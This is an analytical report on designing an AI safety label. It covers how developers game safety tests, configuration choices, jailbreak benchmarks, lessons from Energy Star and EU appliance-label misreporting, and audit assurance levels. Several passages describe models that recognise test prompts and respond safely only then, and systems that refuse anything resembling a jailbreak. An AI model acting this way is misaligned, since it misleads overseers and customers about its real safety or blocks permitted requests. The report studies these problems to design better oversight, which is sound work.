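A developer can also train its model on the test prompts, which teaches the model how to respond to those prompts without making it safer on others. Suppose a model gives forbidden responses to 3% of the prompts it hasn't seen, and 700 of the 1,000 test prompts are public. After the developer trains it to refuse those 700, the model gives about nine forbidden responses on the test, all to the remaining 300 prompts. Its violation rate is now 0.9%, low enough to earn the label, but it still gives forbidden responses to 3% of customers' new requests.

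Developers can train a model on a test's prompts by accident, because published prompts spread across the web and models are trained on web text. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that one safety filter judged 91.0% of published prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of newly written ones. Accidental training on the published prompts might explain the drop. However, there were only 145 new prompts, and many were disguised as business or research requests, so they may have been harder to judge.

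Training a model on questions like those in the test can also raise its score. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model on different amounts of Chatbot Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, which has similar questions. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, with limited benefit on other tasks.

The usual defence is to hide the test. MLCommons keeps the official AILuminate prompts confidential and gives developers separate practice tests, each with 12,000 prompts according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*. If a system does much better on the practice test than on the official one, it has probably learned the practice prompts. The comparison won't reveal a system that has learned the general style of the test if both sets share that style. MLCommons also tells developers in advance that it will test their systems,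 which gives them time to fix real problems but also to train for the test.

A public grader creates the same risk as public prompts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers can raise their scores by optimising against such a grader, without making their systems more robust. The benchmark publishes its grading rubric and error rates but withholds the jailbreaks and the instructions for its AI graders.

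Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty prompts or mistaken grades. As a compromise, Maple and colleagues propose keeping all the evidence and showing it to authorised auditors under controlled conditions. So far this has included a review of the jailbreaks by one member organisation. Employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA co-wrote the paper, so a label that relied on such a test would need a rule about who in those companies may see the prompts.

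When a label relies on developer-reported figures, the developer runs the test itself and so must have the prompts. Even if an outsider sends them through the developer's online service, they arrive on the developer's computers. Singh and colleagues point out that companies running their own models for Chatbot Arena could collect every question users put to those models. A prompt is fully hidden only until its first use, so the certifier has to write new prompts for each round or rely on a promise not to train on the old ones.

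### Testing a system that customers don't get

The invented label requires the test to use the same filters, instructions and tools as the product. Without this rule, a developer could run the test with a strict filter and then loosen it when customers complained about refusals. The reported violation rate would then be accurate only for the strict version, which nobody uses any more. Similarly, Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version of a model ranked on Chatbot Arena was the one available to the public.

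The choice of configuration can change a safety score a lot, even when nobody is trying to cheat. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored more than 60,000 responses from six leading models on four safety benchmarks. It tested the models both directly and through three kinds of scaffold, which is software that organises a model's work. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points. The third, which splits a task among several copies of the model and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

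That average combines opposite effects. On questions that test whether a model echoes the user's opinion, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A certifier therefore couldn't apply a standard correction to convert a direct test's score into one for the finished product.

Part of the change probably came from the format of the questions. The third scaffold often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing them on. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that safety scores differed by about 5 to 20 points when models wrote their own answers to otherwise identical questions instead of choosing from a list. A developer who can choose the format could therefore report a better score without changing the model. The two formats used different scoring methods, so the gap doesn't mean that the models behaved less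 safely in one of them.

Gringras built much of the testing software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in the study, and asks for an independent team to repeat the work. The result for the third scaffold still holds when that model is excluded. The benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and agreement with the user, so these effects may differ in size for a violation rate.

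For its benchmark, MLCommons treats a system as different after any change that affects how it works from start to finish. This bars a developer from testing one configuration and selling another under the same result, but a company that updates its chatbot every week would need 52 tests a year. A less demanding rule would require a new test only for listed changes, such as a new model or a looser filter. Under either rule, an auditor still has to confirm that the developer tested the system it sells.

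### Models that recognise a test

Even a test of the right system can mislead if the system behaves differently during tests. Test prompts often have a recognisable style, and many arrive without any earlier conversation. Developers who reward careful answers to prompts like these during training may unintentionally teach a model to be careful mainly when it sees them.

Suppose a system recognises 80% of the test prompts as tests and always responds safely to those, but gives forbidden responses to 5% of the rest. Its measured violation rate is 20% of 5%, or 1%, which just qualifies for the invented label. Customers whose requests don't look like tests face a rate of 5%. New, secret prompts won't reveal this if they are written in the same style as the old ones.

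The jailbreak benchmark offers some indirect evidence that systems may react to the style of a prompt. It tests each system with a harmful request in plain form and then with the same request disguised by various jailbreaks. Across eight systems, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for disguised ones, but three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe responses to the disguised requests. These three may have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, whatever it asked for. Maple and colleagues also consider that the systems may be robust, may have failed to understand the disguised requests or may have been graded wrongly, and their results don't show which explanation is correct. Recognising a jailbreak also differs somewhat from recognising a test.

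A tester can check whether a system refuses requests because of their style by putting harmless requests in the same disguises. A system that refuses a disguised request for a cake recipe is reacting to the disguise. A certifier could check for test recognition more generally by comparing the violation rate on test prompts with the rate on similar requests in real conversations. People would have to read many conversations to do this, because violations are rare, and the certifier would need the users' permission.

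A developer could meet a cut-off based only on the Resilience Gap, the benchmark's headline figure, by letting its system get worse at handling plain requests. The gap is the share of safe responses to plain requests minus the share of safe responses to disguised ones. A system that scores 99% and 95% has a gap of 4 points. One that scores 80% and 78% has a gap of only 2 points, so it would do better under this cut-off, although it gives far more unsafe responses to both kinds of request. Maple and colleagues advise treating baseline safety and resistance to jailbreaks as separate properties.

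### A metric that rewording can't lower

In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) look for a metric with a mathematical guarantee against one kind of manipulation. They study platforms that recommend content, such as video sites, not AI developers.

In one model, a regulator wants to limit how much harmful content a platform shows. Software gives each item a score from 0 to 1, and the platform passes if the average score of what it shows is below a limit. The platform can present the same harmful post with different captions or wording, and the software scores some of these versions lower than others. The platform can therefore pass by showing the low-scoring versions, without reducing the amount of harmful content it shows.

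Burnat and Davidson prove that a developer can manipulate a metric in this way whenever it scores versions directly and two equivalent versions have different scores. To fix this, they propose that the auditor publish groups of equivalent versions and give every version the highest score in its group. Switching versions within a group then doesn't change the average. This is the smallest change to the scores that makes them equal within each group without lowering any of them.

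The repaired metric also puts a ceiling on harm:

H ≤ M/α + η

Here H is the harmful share of what the platform shows, and M is the average score after the repair. Each group that the auditor labels harmful has a highest score, and α is the lowest of these. Every showing from such a group therefore adds at least α to the total score, so the regulator's limit restricts how many of these showings the platform can include. The last term, η, allows for mistakes in the auditor's labels. If α is 0.85, M is 0.20 and the labels are perfect, at most 23.5% of what the platform shows can be harmful. With the same M, an α of 0.90 and an η of 0.18, the maximum is about 40%.

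The guarantee holds whatever mix of content the platform chooses and whatever its motive, but only within the published groups. It doesn't cover new versions outside those groups, tampering with the labels, or lobbying over which versions count as equivalent. It also becomes useless if the software misses one type of harmful content entirely. For example, if the highest score in one harmful group is 0.05, a measured average of 0.20 gives a ceiling of 400%. η has to limit the error for each version separately, because a platform could choose to show only a version that the auditor mislabelled.

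In an artificial example with ten versions and a limit of 0.20, a platform seeking the most engagement showed 100% harmful content under direct scoring and 7.4% under the repaired metric. Across 500 randomly generated examples, the averages were 100% and 11.6%. These gaps are large partly because every harmful item had a low-scoring twin. Another example used groups from HateCheck, a public set of hate-speech test cases, also with invented scores. The tests agree with the proofs, but they don't show how often a real platform could use this trick, let alone anything about AI models.

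The closest equivalent for a chatbot would be to give the same harmful instructions in words that the grader doesn't recognise. The repair would be to grade each response as harshly as the worst-graded response with the same meaning. But a chatbot can word a response in endless ways, so an auditor couldn't publish complete groups of equivalent responses, and the guarantee doesn't cover wordings outside those groups.

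A label designer could still borrow the idea for prompts by writing five versions of each request and counting the request as failed if any version draws a forbidden response. This worst-case rule is sensible because a determined user will try several wordings, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The designer would also need a new cut-off, because a system that fails 1.2% of prompts would fail about 5.9% of requests if the failures were independent.

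### What the countermeasures cost

It takes very little effort for a developer to register a test in advance by filing a public statement of the system version, configuration, scoring rule and number of runs. The developer then can't choose these after seeing the results. Gringras registered the main experiments this way and calls the practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. The statement should include the scoring rule because, in the same study, detecting refusals by keyword instead of with an AI judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

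Registration can also allow for honest mistakes. Some of the questions Gringras registered turned out not to test the intended property, so Gringras filed an addendum with new questions and kept the originals for comparison. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites PREP-Eval, a proposed protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations, which a label designer may be able to use instead of inventing a procedure.

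A developer could still test in private and register only when it knew it would pass. The certifier can prevent this by releasing the official prompts only after the developer has registered, so that the first run on those prompts is the official one. Combining registration with this later release probably gives the most benefit for the effort of the measures here.

Disclosing every run also takes little effort. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of unreleased versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. But if a safety label required developers to publish all their internal tests, they would have a reason to run fewer and might find fewer problems. A disclosure rule should therefore cover only tests on the official prompts.

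MLCommons addresses selective reporting by prohibiting anyone from publishing AILuminate results other than the official ones. Developers can practise as much as they like, but they can't advertise the best score from their practice runs. Disclosure needs reliable records, and *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes keeping evidence in a timestamped collection that allows additions but no changes. This would stop a developer from altering a bad result after recording it, but it wouldn't reveal runs the developer never recorded.

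If a new hidden prompt costs $20 to write and check, a set of 1,000 costs $20,000 and a set of 10,000 costs $200,000. That is little for a developer that expects to earn $10 million from the label, but a start-up might not be able to afford it. The certifier could split the cost among many developers by testing them all with the same set on the same day, before the prompts can leak.

Random retests by an outsider cover the most routes to the cut-off, because the developer no longer chooses the prompts, the configuration or the run. They don't solve test recognition, and they are expensive. The incentive model gives a rough estimate of how many are needed. Penalties alone deter all manipulation only if the chance of detection reaches one third. A system with a true rate of 1.2% fails a 1,000-prompt retest about 65% of the time, so the certifier would have to retest about half of all label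 holders. However, an honest developer whose system has a true rate of 0.8% would fail 18% of such retests, and a $30 million fine for bad luck could not be justified. With 10,000 prompts and a limit of 100 violations, the 1.2% system fails 97% of the time and the 0.8% system about 1%, so retesting slightly more than a third of label holders would be enough.

Even a reliable retest can't prove manipulation, since the 1.2% system may have passed its first test by luck. It would be fairer to withdraw the label after a failed retest and fine developers only for breaking a rule, such as hiding a run. But withdrawal alone is a weak deterrent, because a developer would still manipulate whenever the expected gain, (1 − p)G, is greater than the cost, kd². At the costs assumed above, disguising a gap of 0.2 points costs $100,000, so a developer would do it unless the chance of detection were at least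 99%.

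## What happened to labels in other industries

The incentive model used invented amounts of money because AI labels are too new for real figures to exist. Energy labels for refrigerators, washing machines and cars are much older, so economists have been able to study how manufacturers behave near a cut-off. In one case, government investigators tested how easily they could get a label for products that did not exist.

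### Products that stop at the cut-off

In *Bunching with the Stars*, Houde (2022) compared the electricity use that manufacturers reported for full-size refrigerators between 2003 and 2010 with the legal maximum for each model's type. Most models just met either the legal maximum or the Energy Star requirement.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raised the required saving from 10% to 15% in January 2004 and to 20% in April 2008. Manufacturers brought out models that met the new requirement during the usual year's notice before each change, then discontinued the models that had lost the label. No law obliged them to do this, so it is good evidence that a voluntary label can change products quickly.

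Few models saved much more energy than Energy Star required, unless the EPA had already announced a stricter requirement. Buyers who rely on the mark see only whether a product has it, so they don't reward larger savings. Houde also suggests that manufacturers may hold back better technology so that the regulator will set a weaker requirement. An AI developer with a violation rate of 0.9% would have the same two reasons not to aim for 0.3%.

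Manufacturers could also meet the requirement through choices that have little to do with efficiency. The legal maximum for a refrigerator's electricity use depends on its volume, the position of its freezer and whether it has an ice maker. Manufacturers chose combinations of size and electricity use that matched the formulas exactly. An AI label that allowed agents a higher violation rate than chatbots would give a developer a reason to call its chatbot an agent.

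Houde also estimated that the mark raised a refrigerator's price by 1% to 6%, using three natural experiments, in which outside events help separate the mark's effect from that of a product's other features. The average buyer was willing to pay $16 to $75 for the mark, or 1.2% to 5.7% of the average price. This average includes buyers who ignore the mark, and those who rely on it value it far more. Houde calls the match between the two ranges exact, though both are wide. The match suggests that manufacturers and retailers captured most of the value that buyers put on the mark.

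Kesselring (2025), in *Energy labels in the European Union*, found that washing machine sales were strongly concentrated around the cut-offs between the label's classes, but that machines in a better class did not cost more because of it. Kesselring argues that competition between manufacturers prevented a price premium. A label can therefore increase a company's sales even if the company can't raise its prices. Fewer companies supply frontier AI than washing machines, which makes a premium more likely, but cheap open models limit what those companies can charge.

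The European label, which has several classes, also seems to have avoided some of the stagnation seen above the Energy Star requirement. A new group of machines appeared at the cut-off for its highest class. This fits the argument for finer grades, since a company that has reached one cut-off still has another to aim for. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two studies cover different products and markets.

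Energy Star tried something similar in May 2011, with a pilot scheme to recognise the most efficient products that already had its mark. By August, 78 models in five product categories had qualified, according to *Energy Star* (2011), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. Many of the companies GAO interviewed disliked the scheme because it created two classes of Energy Star product and might make the ordinary mark look second-rate.

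### Better products or better paperwork

Houde's data show the electricity use that manufacturers *reported*, so a cluster of models at exactly 20% below the maximum could come from careful engineering or from false figures. The changes in product lines suggest that much of the clustering came from engineering, but until 2011 most manufacturers could get the mark without an independent test.

In *Cold case*, Goeschl (2019) separated the two explanations by comparing reported figures with independent measurements. The EU requires manufacturers to certify the energy efficiency of their own refrigerators and freezers, and the figure they report determines the class on the label. Goeschl collected test data on 212 appliances sold before and after the EU introduced the label.

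| | Figures from manufacturers | Figures from independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before the label | No evidence of bunching; much less understatement of energy use than later | The basis for comparison |
| Under the label | Bunching at the class boundaries; the average model's energy use understated | No evidence of bunching |

If manufacturers had designed appliances to land just inside a class, the independent tests would have shown bunching too. Random measurement error can't easily explain the difference either, because it would not cluster at the class boundaries. Goeschl attributes well over half of the gap between the two sets of figures to systematic causes.

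The comparison over time matters most for AI. Manufacturers already reported efficiency figures before the label, and those figures were considerably more accurate. The label gave them a reason to exaggerate. Other things may have changed in the same period, and 212 appliances is a modest sample, so Goeschl says only that the label "plausibly induces misreporting". Still, even if developers have reported a figure honestly for years, a designer should not assume that it will stay reliable once a label depends on it. Safety results in today's system cards may be more accurate than they would be under the invented label.

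Carmakers hit their targets just as precisely. To economists, a "notch" is a point where a small change in behaviour leads to a jump in a tax or subsidy. In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found that carmakers manipulated their ratings so that cars just qualified for better treatment under two American policies, the Gas Guzzler Tax on cars that use a lot of fuel and the mandatory fuel-economy label. A carmaker could do this honestly by adjusting the car itself, so the result is weaker evidence of lying than Goeschl's, but it shows that the behaviour isn't limited to voluntary labels. Making an AI label compulsory would bring in developers who would otherwise stay out, but it wouldn't stop developers from aiming at the cut-off.

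Some appliances may have behaved differently during tests than in normal use. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that *Consumer Reports* and officials from the Department of Energy's inspector general found that manufacturers may use computer controls to manipulate the results of energy tests. A refrigerator with such a control poses the same problem as a chatbot that recognises test prompts. An accredited laboratory could follow the official procedure exactly and still get a figure that doesn't match the refrigerator's energy use in a home.

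### Why a bunching test needs many products

To test for bunching, a researcher sorts the reported figures into narrow bins and fits a smooth curve to the bins that are well away from the cut-off. Extending the curve across the cut-off gives an estimate of how many products each nearby bin would contain without the label. The excess is

B = Σ (nⱼ − cⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of products in bin j, cⱼ is the number that the curve predicts, and the sum covers the bins just on the passing side.

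Suppose the curve predicts 40 refrigerators in the bin just above a 20% saving and 40 in the bin just below, but the actual numbers are 95 and 12. The upper bin has 55 more models than predicted and the lower bin has 28 fewer, so about half of the extra models could have come from the bin just below, and the others from further away. A density test, which is a similar method, estimates the height of the distribution separately on each side of the cut-off and checks for a sudden jump between them.

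Both methods need many products. By the end of 2009, Energy Star covered more than 40,000 models from over 2,400 manufacturers, while the latest AI Safety Index graded only nine companies.

A simplified version of the test uses only the figures close to the cut-off and assumes that, without gaming, each is equally likely to fall on either side. If half of the developers that would have narrowly failed find a way to pass, the share of passes rises from 50% to 75%. The researcher reports bunching only if so many passes would occur by chance no more than 5% of the time.

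| Figures near the cut-off | Passes needed to announce bunching | Chance of detecting the gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Impossible | 0% |
| 9 | 8 | 30% |
| 20 | 15 | 62% |
| 50 | 32 | 97% |

With four developers near the cut-off, even four passes would not prove bunching, because all four would pass by chance one time in 16 (6.25%). The row for nine companies is already optimistic, since all nine would need figures close to the same cut-off. A researcher who finds no bunching among frontier developers has therefore learned almost nothing about whether they game the label.

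A researcher could get more figures by counting each hazard separately. Nine companies graded on AILuminate's 12 hazards would supply 108. These would carry much less information than 108 unrelated figures, because a developer that adds one broad filter, or trains on the whole practice test, changes its results on many hazards at once. Treating the figures as unrelated would make false alarms more likely.

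A voluntary label creates another difficulty because researchers also need figures for products that failed. Manufacturers report the electricity use of all American refrigerators, whether or not they have the Energy Star mark. But an AI developer with a violation rate of 1.1% may not apply for the hypothetical label, so a public register would show only rates of 1% or less. The absence of rates above 1% would look like gaming even if every developer had been honest. The certifier would have to publish failed results too, at least without names, to make a bunching test possible.

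If developers manipulated their results to meet a label's cut-off, the randomness of AI tests would help reveal it. A manufacturer can build a refrigerator that uses 20.5% less energy and expect a test to confirm it, but a developer whose system has a true violation rate of 0.9% will still get more than ten violations in about 29% of tests with 1,000 fresh prompts. Honest results should therefore fall on both sides of a cut-off of ten. Many results of nine and ten violations in a register, with hardly any of 11 or 12, would be a sign that developers were hiding failed runs or altering their figures. Detecting that pattern takes dozens of results.

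Goeschl's method suits a small industry better, because comparing a reported figure with an independent one can reveal a problem at a single company without data from others. Suppose a developer reports nine violations in 1,000 prompts, and an independent test with 1,000 fresh prompts of the same kind finds 20. If the true rate were the same in both tests, the independent test would find at least 20 of the 29 violations only about 3% of the time. This result would justify a closer look, though it wouldn't prove dishonesty.

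### Fifteen certificates for products that did not exist

These studies concern real products whose makers may have adjusted a figure in their favor. GAO tested whether Energy Star would accept products that did not exist. Between June 2009 and March 2010, its investigators set up four fake manufacturing companies, each with a website and a rented mailbox, and applied to join the program. All four became partners, which gave them access to the logo. The investigators then submitted 20 invented products with figures chosen to meet the requirements.

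Energy Star certified 15 of the products and refused two. GAO withdrew the other three because it had received no decision by the end of the investigation. Some of the approvals, as GAO describes them, were remarkably quick or careless:

| Invented product | What happened |
|---|---|
| Alarm clock powered by petrol, the size of a small generator | Approved without any question about its claimed efficiency or a look at the company's website |
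| Geothermal heat pump, more efficient than any on Energy Star's list | Approved without any question about the figures |
| Computer monitor | Approved within 30 minutes |
| Refrigerator | Approved and listed on the Energy Star website within 24 hours |

The refrigerator is more instructive than the more famous alarm clock. Anyone who read the clock's description would have rejected it, but the refrigerator's form was plausible and complete, so a careful reader would have had no reason to refuse it. An automated grader such as Valid-AI-ted might catch an AI equivalent of the clock but not of the refrigerator.

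GAO blamed the approvals mainly on Energy Star's failure to verify the energy data that manufacturers reported. Only four of the 20 products needed third-party confirmation. This control worked in two of those cases because Energy Star required verification by a firm it had chosen. In another, GAO got around the control by declaring that its product met a safety standard for ozone emissions, and nobody checked the declaration. A requirement for outside evidence is therefore of little use if applicants can provide the assurance themselves.

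Real companies contacted two of the fake firms to buy products because the firms were listed as Energy Star partners. The heat pump and the refrigerator qualified for tax credits or state rebates. With few exceptions, federal agencies had to buy Energy Star products or ones that the Department of Energy had designated as efficient. The government had also set aside about $300 million for rebates on efficient appliances. Every such benefit makes a false label more profitable. If governments required an AI safety label for their own purchases, they would increase the reward for both honest and dishonest developers.

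GAO tested whether the programme would stop a determined liar, so the figure of 15 out of 20 doesn't show what share of Energy Star products were fraudulent, or even that any were. Most manufacturers have a reason not to lie, because they have factories, customers and a reputation to lose.

Officials from the Department of Energy and the EPA accepted that the programme relied on self-certification, but pointed to tests of products already on sale and to companies checking their competitors. GAO had not examined either safeguard in its covert test. In 2008, after competitors complained, LG agreed with the Department of Energy on how to test certain refrigerators, which was some evidence that the safeguards worked. But the EPA's inspector general had reported in 2007 that there was no evidence that self-certification was effective, and in 2008 *Consumer Reports* said much the same about competitors'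 checks.

Even an honest manufacturer could report inaccurate figures. During a federal investigation, Haier found that a defective part might have made four of its freezer models use more electricity than it had reported. A programme that only checks whether a company is honest won't catch this kind of mistake, but testing the product might.

### Outside testing, and its price

Energy Star required third-party certification from 1 January 2011. Manufacturers had to test each product in an accredited laboratory and submit the results before using the label. The agencies that run the label also expanded a programme that retests products taken from shop shelves. The EPA had received about 10,000 new product submissions by May 2011, so manufacturers were still seeking the label under the stricter process.

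The two agencies had already agreed to most of this reform in September 2009, and according to GAO, they were finalising their plans when the covert test became public. Embarrassment over the alarm clock probably made the change harder to delay or weaken. Houde attributes the change to GAO's investigation and describes a less complete reform than the agreement promised. In this description, some manufacturers or technologies need third-party certification, while others can still submit a list of qualifying products.

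There is also little direct evidence of how well the new system prevented fraud. GAO's 2011 report relied on documents and interviews and did not repeat the covert test. The case for the reform is strong mainly because it closed the gap the investigators had used. A label designer could get better evidence by submitting a few fictitious or deliberately faulty applications each year and publishing how many were approved.

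Manufacturers objected to the cost of certification. Before 2011 the mark had cost them almost nothing, because Energy Star used the electricity measurements they already had to make for the legal maximum and the EnergyGuide label. Some told GAO that the new cost might lead them to take part less. They also complained that the label had become necessary to sell in many markets, yet companies had no independent body to appeal to if the EPA disqualified a product. GAO interviewed a random sample of 23 manufacturers, too few to show how common these views were.

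The complaint about appeals matters for AI because an honest developer can fail a test by chance. A retest with fresh prompts would be fairer than a legal argument over a narrow failure, such as 11 violations when the limit is ten.

Houde also modelled what would happen if companies paid a licensing fee to fund the programme. Buyers would pay almost all of the fee through higher prices, and profits would hardly change. A small fee could easily cover the programme's costs, but in every version of the model the fee left society slightly worse off because fewer people bought efficient products. Houde takes this as an argument for public funding. A fee for an AI label might similarly raise the price of labelled systems relative to unlabelled ones, although nobody has estimated by how much.

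Energy Star shows the risk of depending on public money. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to dissolve the EPA office that ran it. More than 1,000 manufacturers, home builders, advocacy groups and local governments had already asked the administration to keep the programme, and Congress later gave it just over $33 million. By then staff losses had slowed the certification of new products, according to an industry group quoted in KIOS's *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it* (2026). Almost nine in ten Americans recognise the logo, but most would have had no way to notice the delay.

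Legislation passed in 2025 also ends two energy tax credits based on Energy Star, one for homes and one for commercial buildings, by the end of 2026, according to Window and Door's *Energy Star Is Alive, but Its Future Remains Unclear*.

On 3 March 2026 the Department of Energy took over the lead role in Energy Star under a ten-year agreement, according to Mondaq's *DOE's Energy Star Takeover And Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift*. The agreement (DOE and EPA, 2026) gave the agencies 90 days to settle a transition plan. They published one on 28 August, almost three months after the deadline. The full transfer, including the databases, is expected by July 2027, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR*.

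The department already develops the test procedures and enforces the legal limits on electricity use, so the move may put one agency in charge of both testing and enforcement. It is less certain how actively the department will enforce the rules. On the day of the agreement it sued the air-conditioner maker Friedrich for breaking mandatory certification and efficiency rules, but Mondaq notes that this followed 14 months with little public evidence of enforcement. The number of inspections will affect a manufacturer's decision about whether to shade a figure more than which agency owns the label.

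### How much of this applies to AI

The appliance evidence is strongest on incentives. Refrigerator makers and chatbot developers both gain from a label, know the cut-off in advance and have better information than the certifier, so chatbot developers will probably aim at the cut-off as refrigerator makers did. The evidence is weaker on whether the same remedies will work for AI, because appliances are easier to test independently.

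A refrigerator model keeps largely the same design for as long as it is on sale. Energy Star planned to review its requirements for household appliances at least every three years and those for office equipment, which it considered "rapidly evolving", about every two. A chatbot may change several times in a month, so a laboratory that took six weeks to issue a certificate would often be certifying a version that customers could no longer use.

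Appliance testers also agree on what a kilowatt-hour is, though they may argue about how often to open a refrigerator's door during a test. Companies and regulators have had similar arguments over test methods. Developers, graders and users, however, disagree about which chatbot responses are unsafe. An independent laboratory can therefore determine whether a manufacturer reported the right number of kilowatt-hours, but an independent AI evaluator may only add another opinion.

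AI is easier to check than appliances in one respect. To test a refrigerator, someone has to buy it, transport it and run it in a controlled room. An evaluator can open an ordinary customer account with a chatbot company and send 1,000 prompts the same afternoon, without identifying themselves. Competitors could do this too, as appliance makers already do with one another's products. They would have a motive to find failures, so the certifier should respond to their complaints by running its own test rather than accepting their results.

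The best argument for letting developers report their own figures is that self-reporting is fast and cheap, and can keep up with products that change every week. Whether it can also be honest depends on what happens after the label is granted. Suppose 300 systems hold the invented label, each changes ten times a year, and an independent test costs $20,000. Testing every version before release would take 3,000 tests and cost $60 million a year. Testing 100 systems chosen at random each year would cost $2 million. A developer that misreported its violation rate all year would face a one-in-three chance of being tested. In the incentive model, that chance was enough to stop manipulation if a test always detected it and a large penalty followed.

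Random testing brings these savings but examines only the version on sale that day. A developer that used an unsafe version for one month of the year would have about a one in 36 chance of being tested during that month. Spot checks therefore work best against lasting misconduct, and the certifier might still want to test major new models before release. A month of unsafe responses may be tolerable from a chatbot that gives recipes, but it would not be from a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

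Energy Star before 2011 is weak evidence against this kind of system because it relied on self-reporting with little verification. Goeschl's results are a better warning, because the EU relied on manufacturers to certify their own products and they appear to have misreported. Neither case shows how well self-reporting would work with frequent random tests and heavy penalties. Ordinary manufacturers might report honestly under those conditions, and this would cost far less than certifying every version.

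Random product tests can't check condition (b), however. For the compute share, the checker has to get inside the company and examine its records.

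## Checking the developer's figures

An auditor inside the company may read ten records or ten thousand, so readers of the label need to know how much confidence the audit deserves. Accountants call this confidence "assurance" and distinguish two levels. For *limited* assurance, the auditor asks questions, looks for inconsistencies and reports finding no sign that the claim is wrong. For *reasonable* assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state that the claim is correct in every important respect, though the auditor may still be mistaken.

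Whether a checker finds errors in a developer's test records depends partly on sample size. If 5% of the records are wrong, a checker who picks ten at random has a 60% chance of seeing no errors. With 59 records, that chance falls to 5%. The extra work is worthwhile when a mistake would do a lot of harm.

### Four levels for AI developers

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes, while those at the two higher levels are also meant to catch deception.

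| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months, at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Prompts to several versions of a system, with filters on or off; written statements from the company | Part of the models' internals; samples of logs; compute records; safety documents; staff in several departments | All models' internals; detailed compute accounts; any process or decision | Tamper-evident logs; physical sites at short notice; all parts of the organisation |
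| Methods | Private tests; limited attempts to break safeguards; review of documents | Repeating some of the company's tests; longer attacks; interviews; matching the tested model to the deployed one | Constant automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Checks built into the hardware; unannounced inspections; several independent teams; rewards for whistleblowers |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents; basic safeguard failures | Sloppiness; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice where the auditor looks | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
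| Cannot detect | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; compromised chip supplies | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in long-used cryptography |
| Expected readiness | Already possible in January 2026 | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |
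| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates, and Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to them.

An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of the developer's statements without checking them. For the invented label, the auditor could measure the violation rate with its own prompts but would have to rely on the developer's figure for the compute share. Brundage and colleagues concede that auditing standards in some other fields wouldn't count this as an audit. They still recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

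At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. If a developer ran a test ten times and reported the best result, the auditor could find the other nine runs in the logs. It would probably miss them if the developer had carefully doctored the logs, because AAL-2 rests on the assumption that the developer isn't actively deceiving the auditor. AAL-3 drops most of that assumption, and AAL-4 drops nearly all of it. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, which require far more assurance than a label for customer service chatbots.

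Even a review of documents can find serious faults. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research and development section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, with access to some non-public material, and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. These criticisms did not depend on finding a false figure, so an auditor of a label should also ask whether an accurate figure supports the claim next to it.

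### Have the dates for 2026 held?

Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of 2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. Auditors had made some progress by then. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report covered one month and one kind of risk, misaligned AI agents working inside the companies.

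Longer engagements began in the autumn, after several companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The team still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

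OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four outside organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods.

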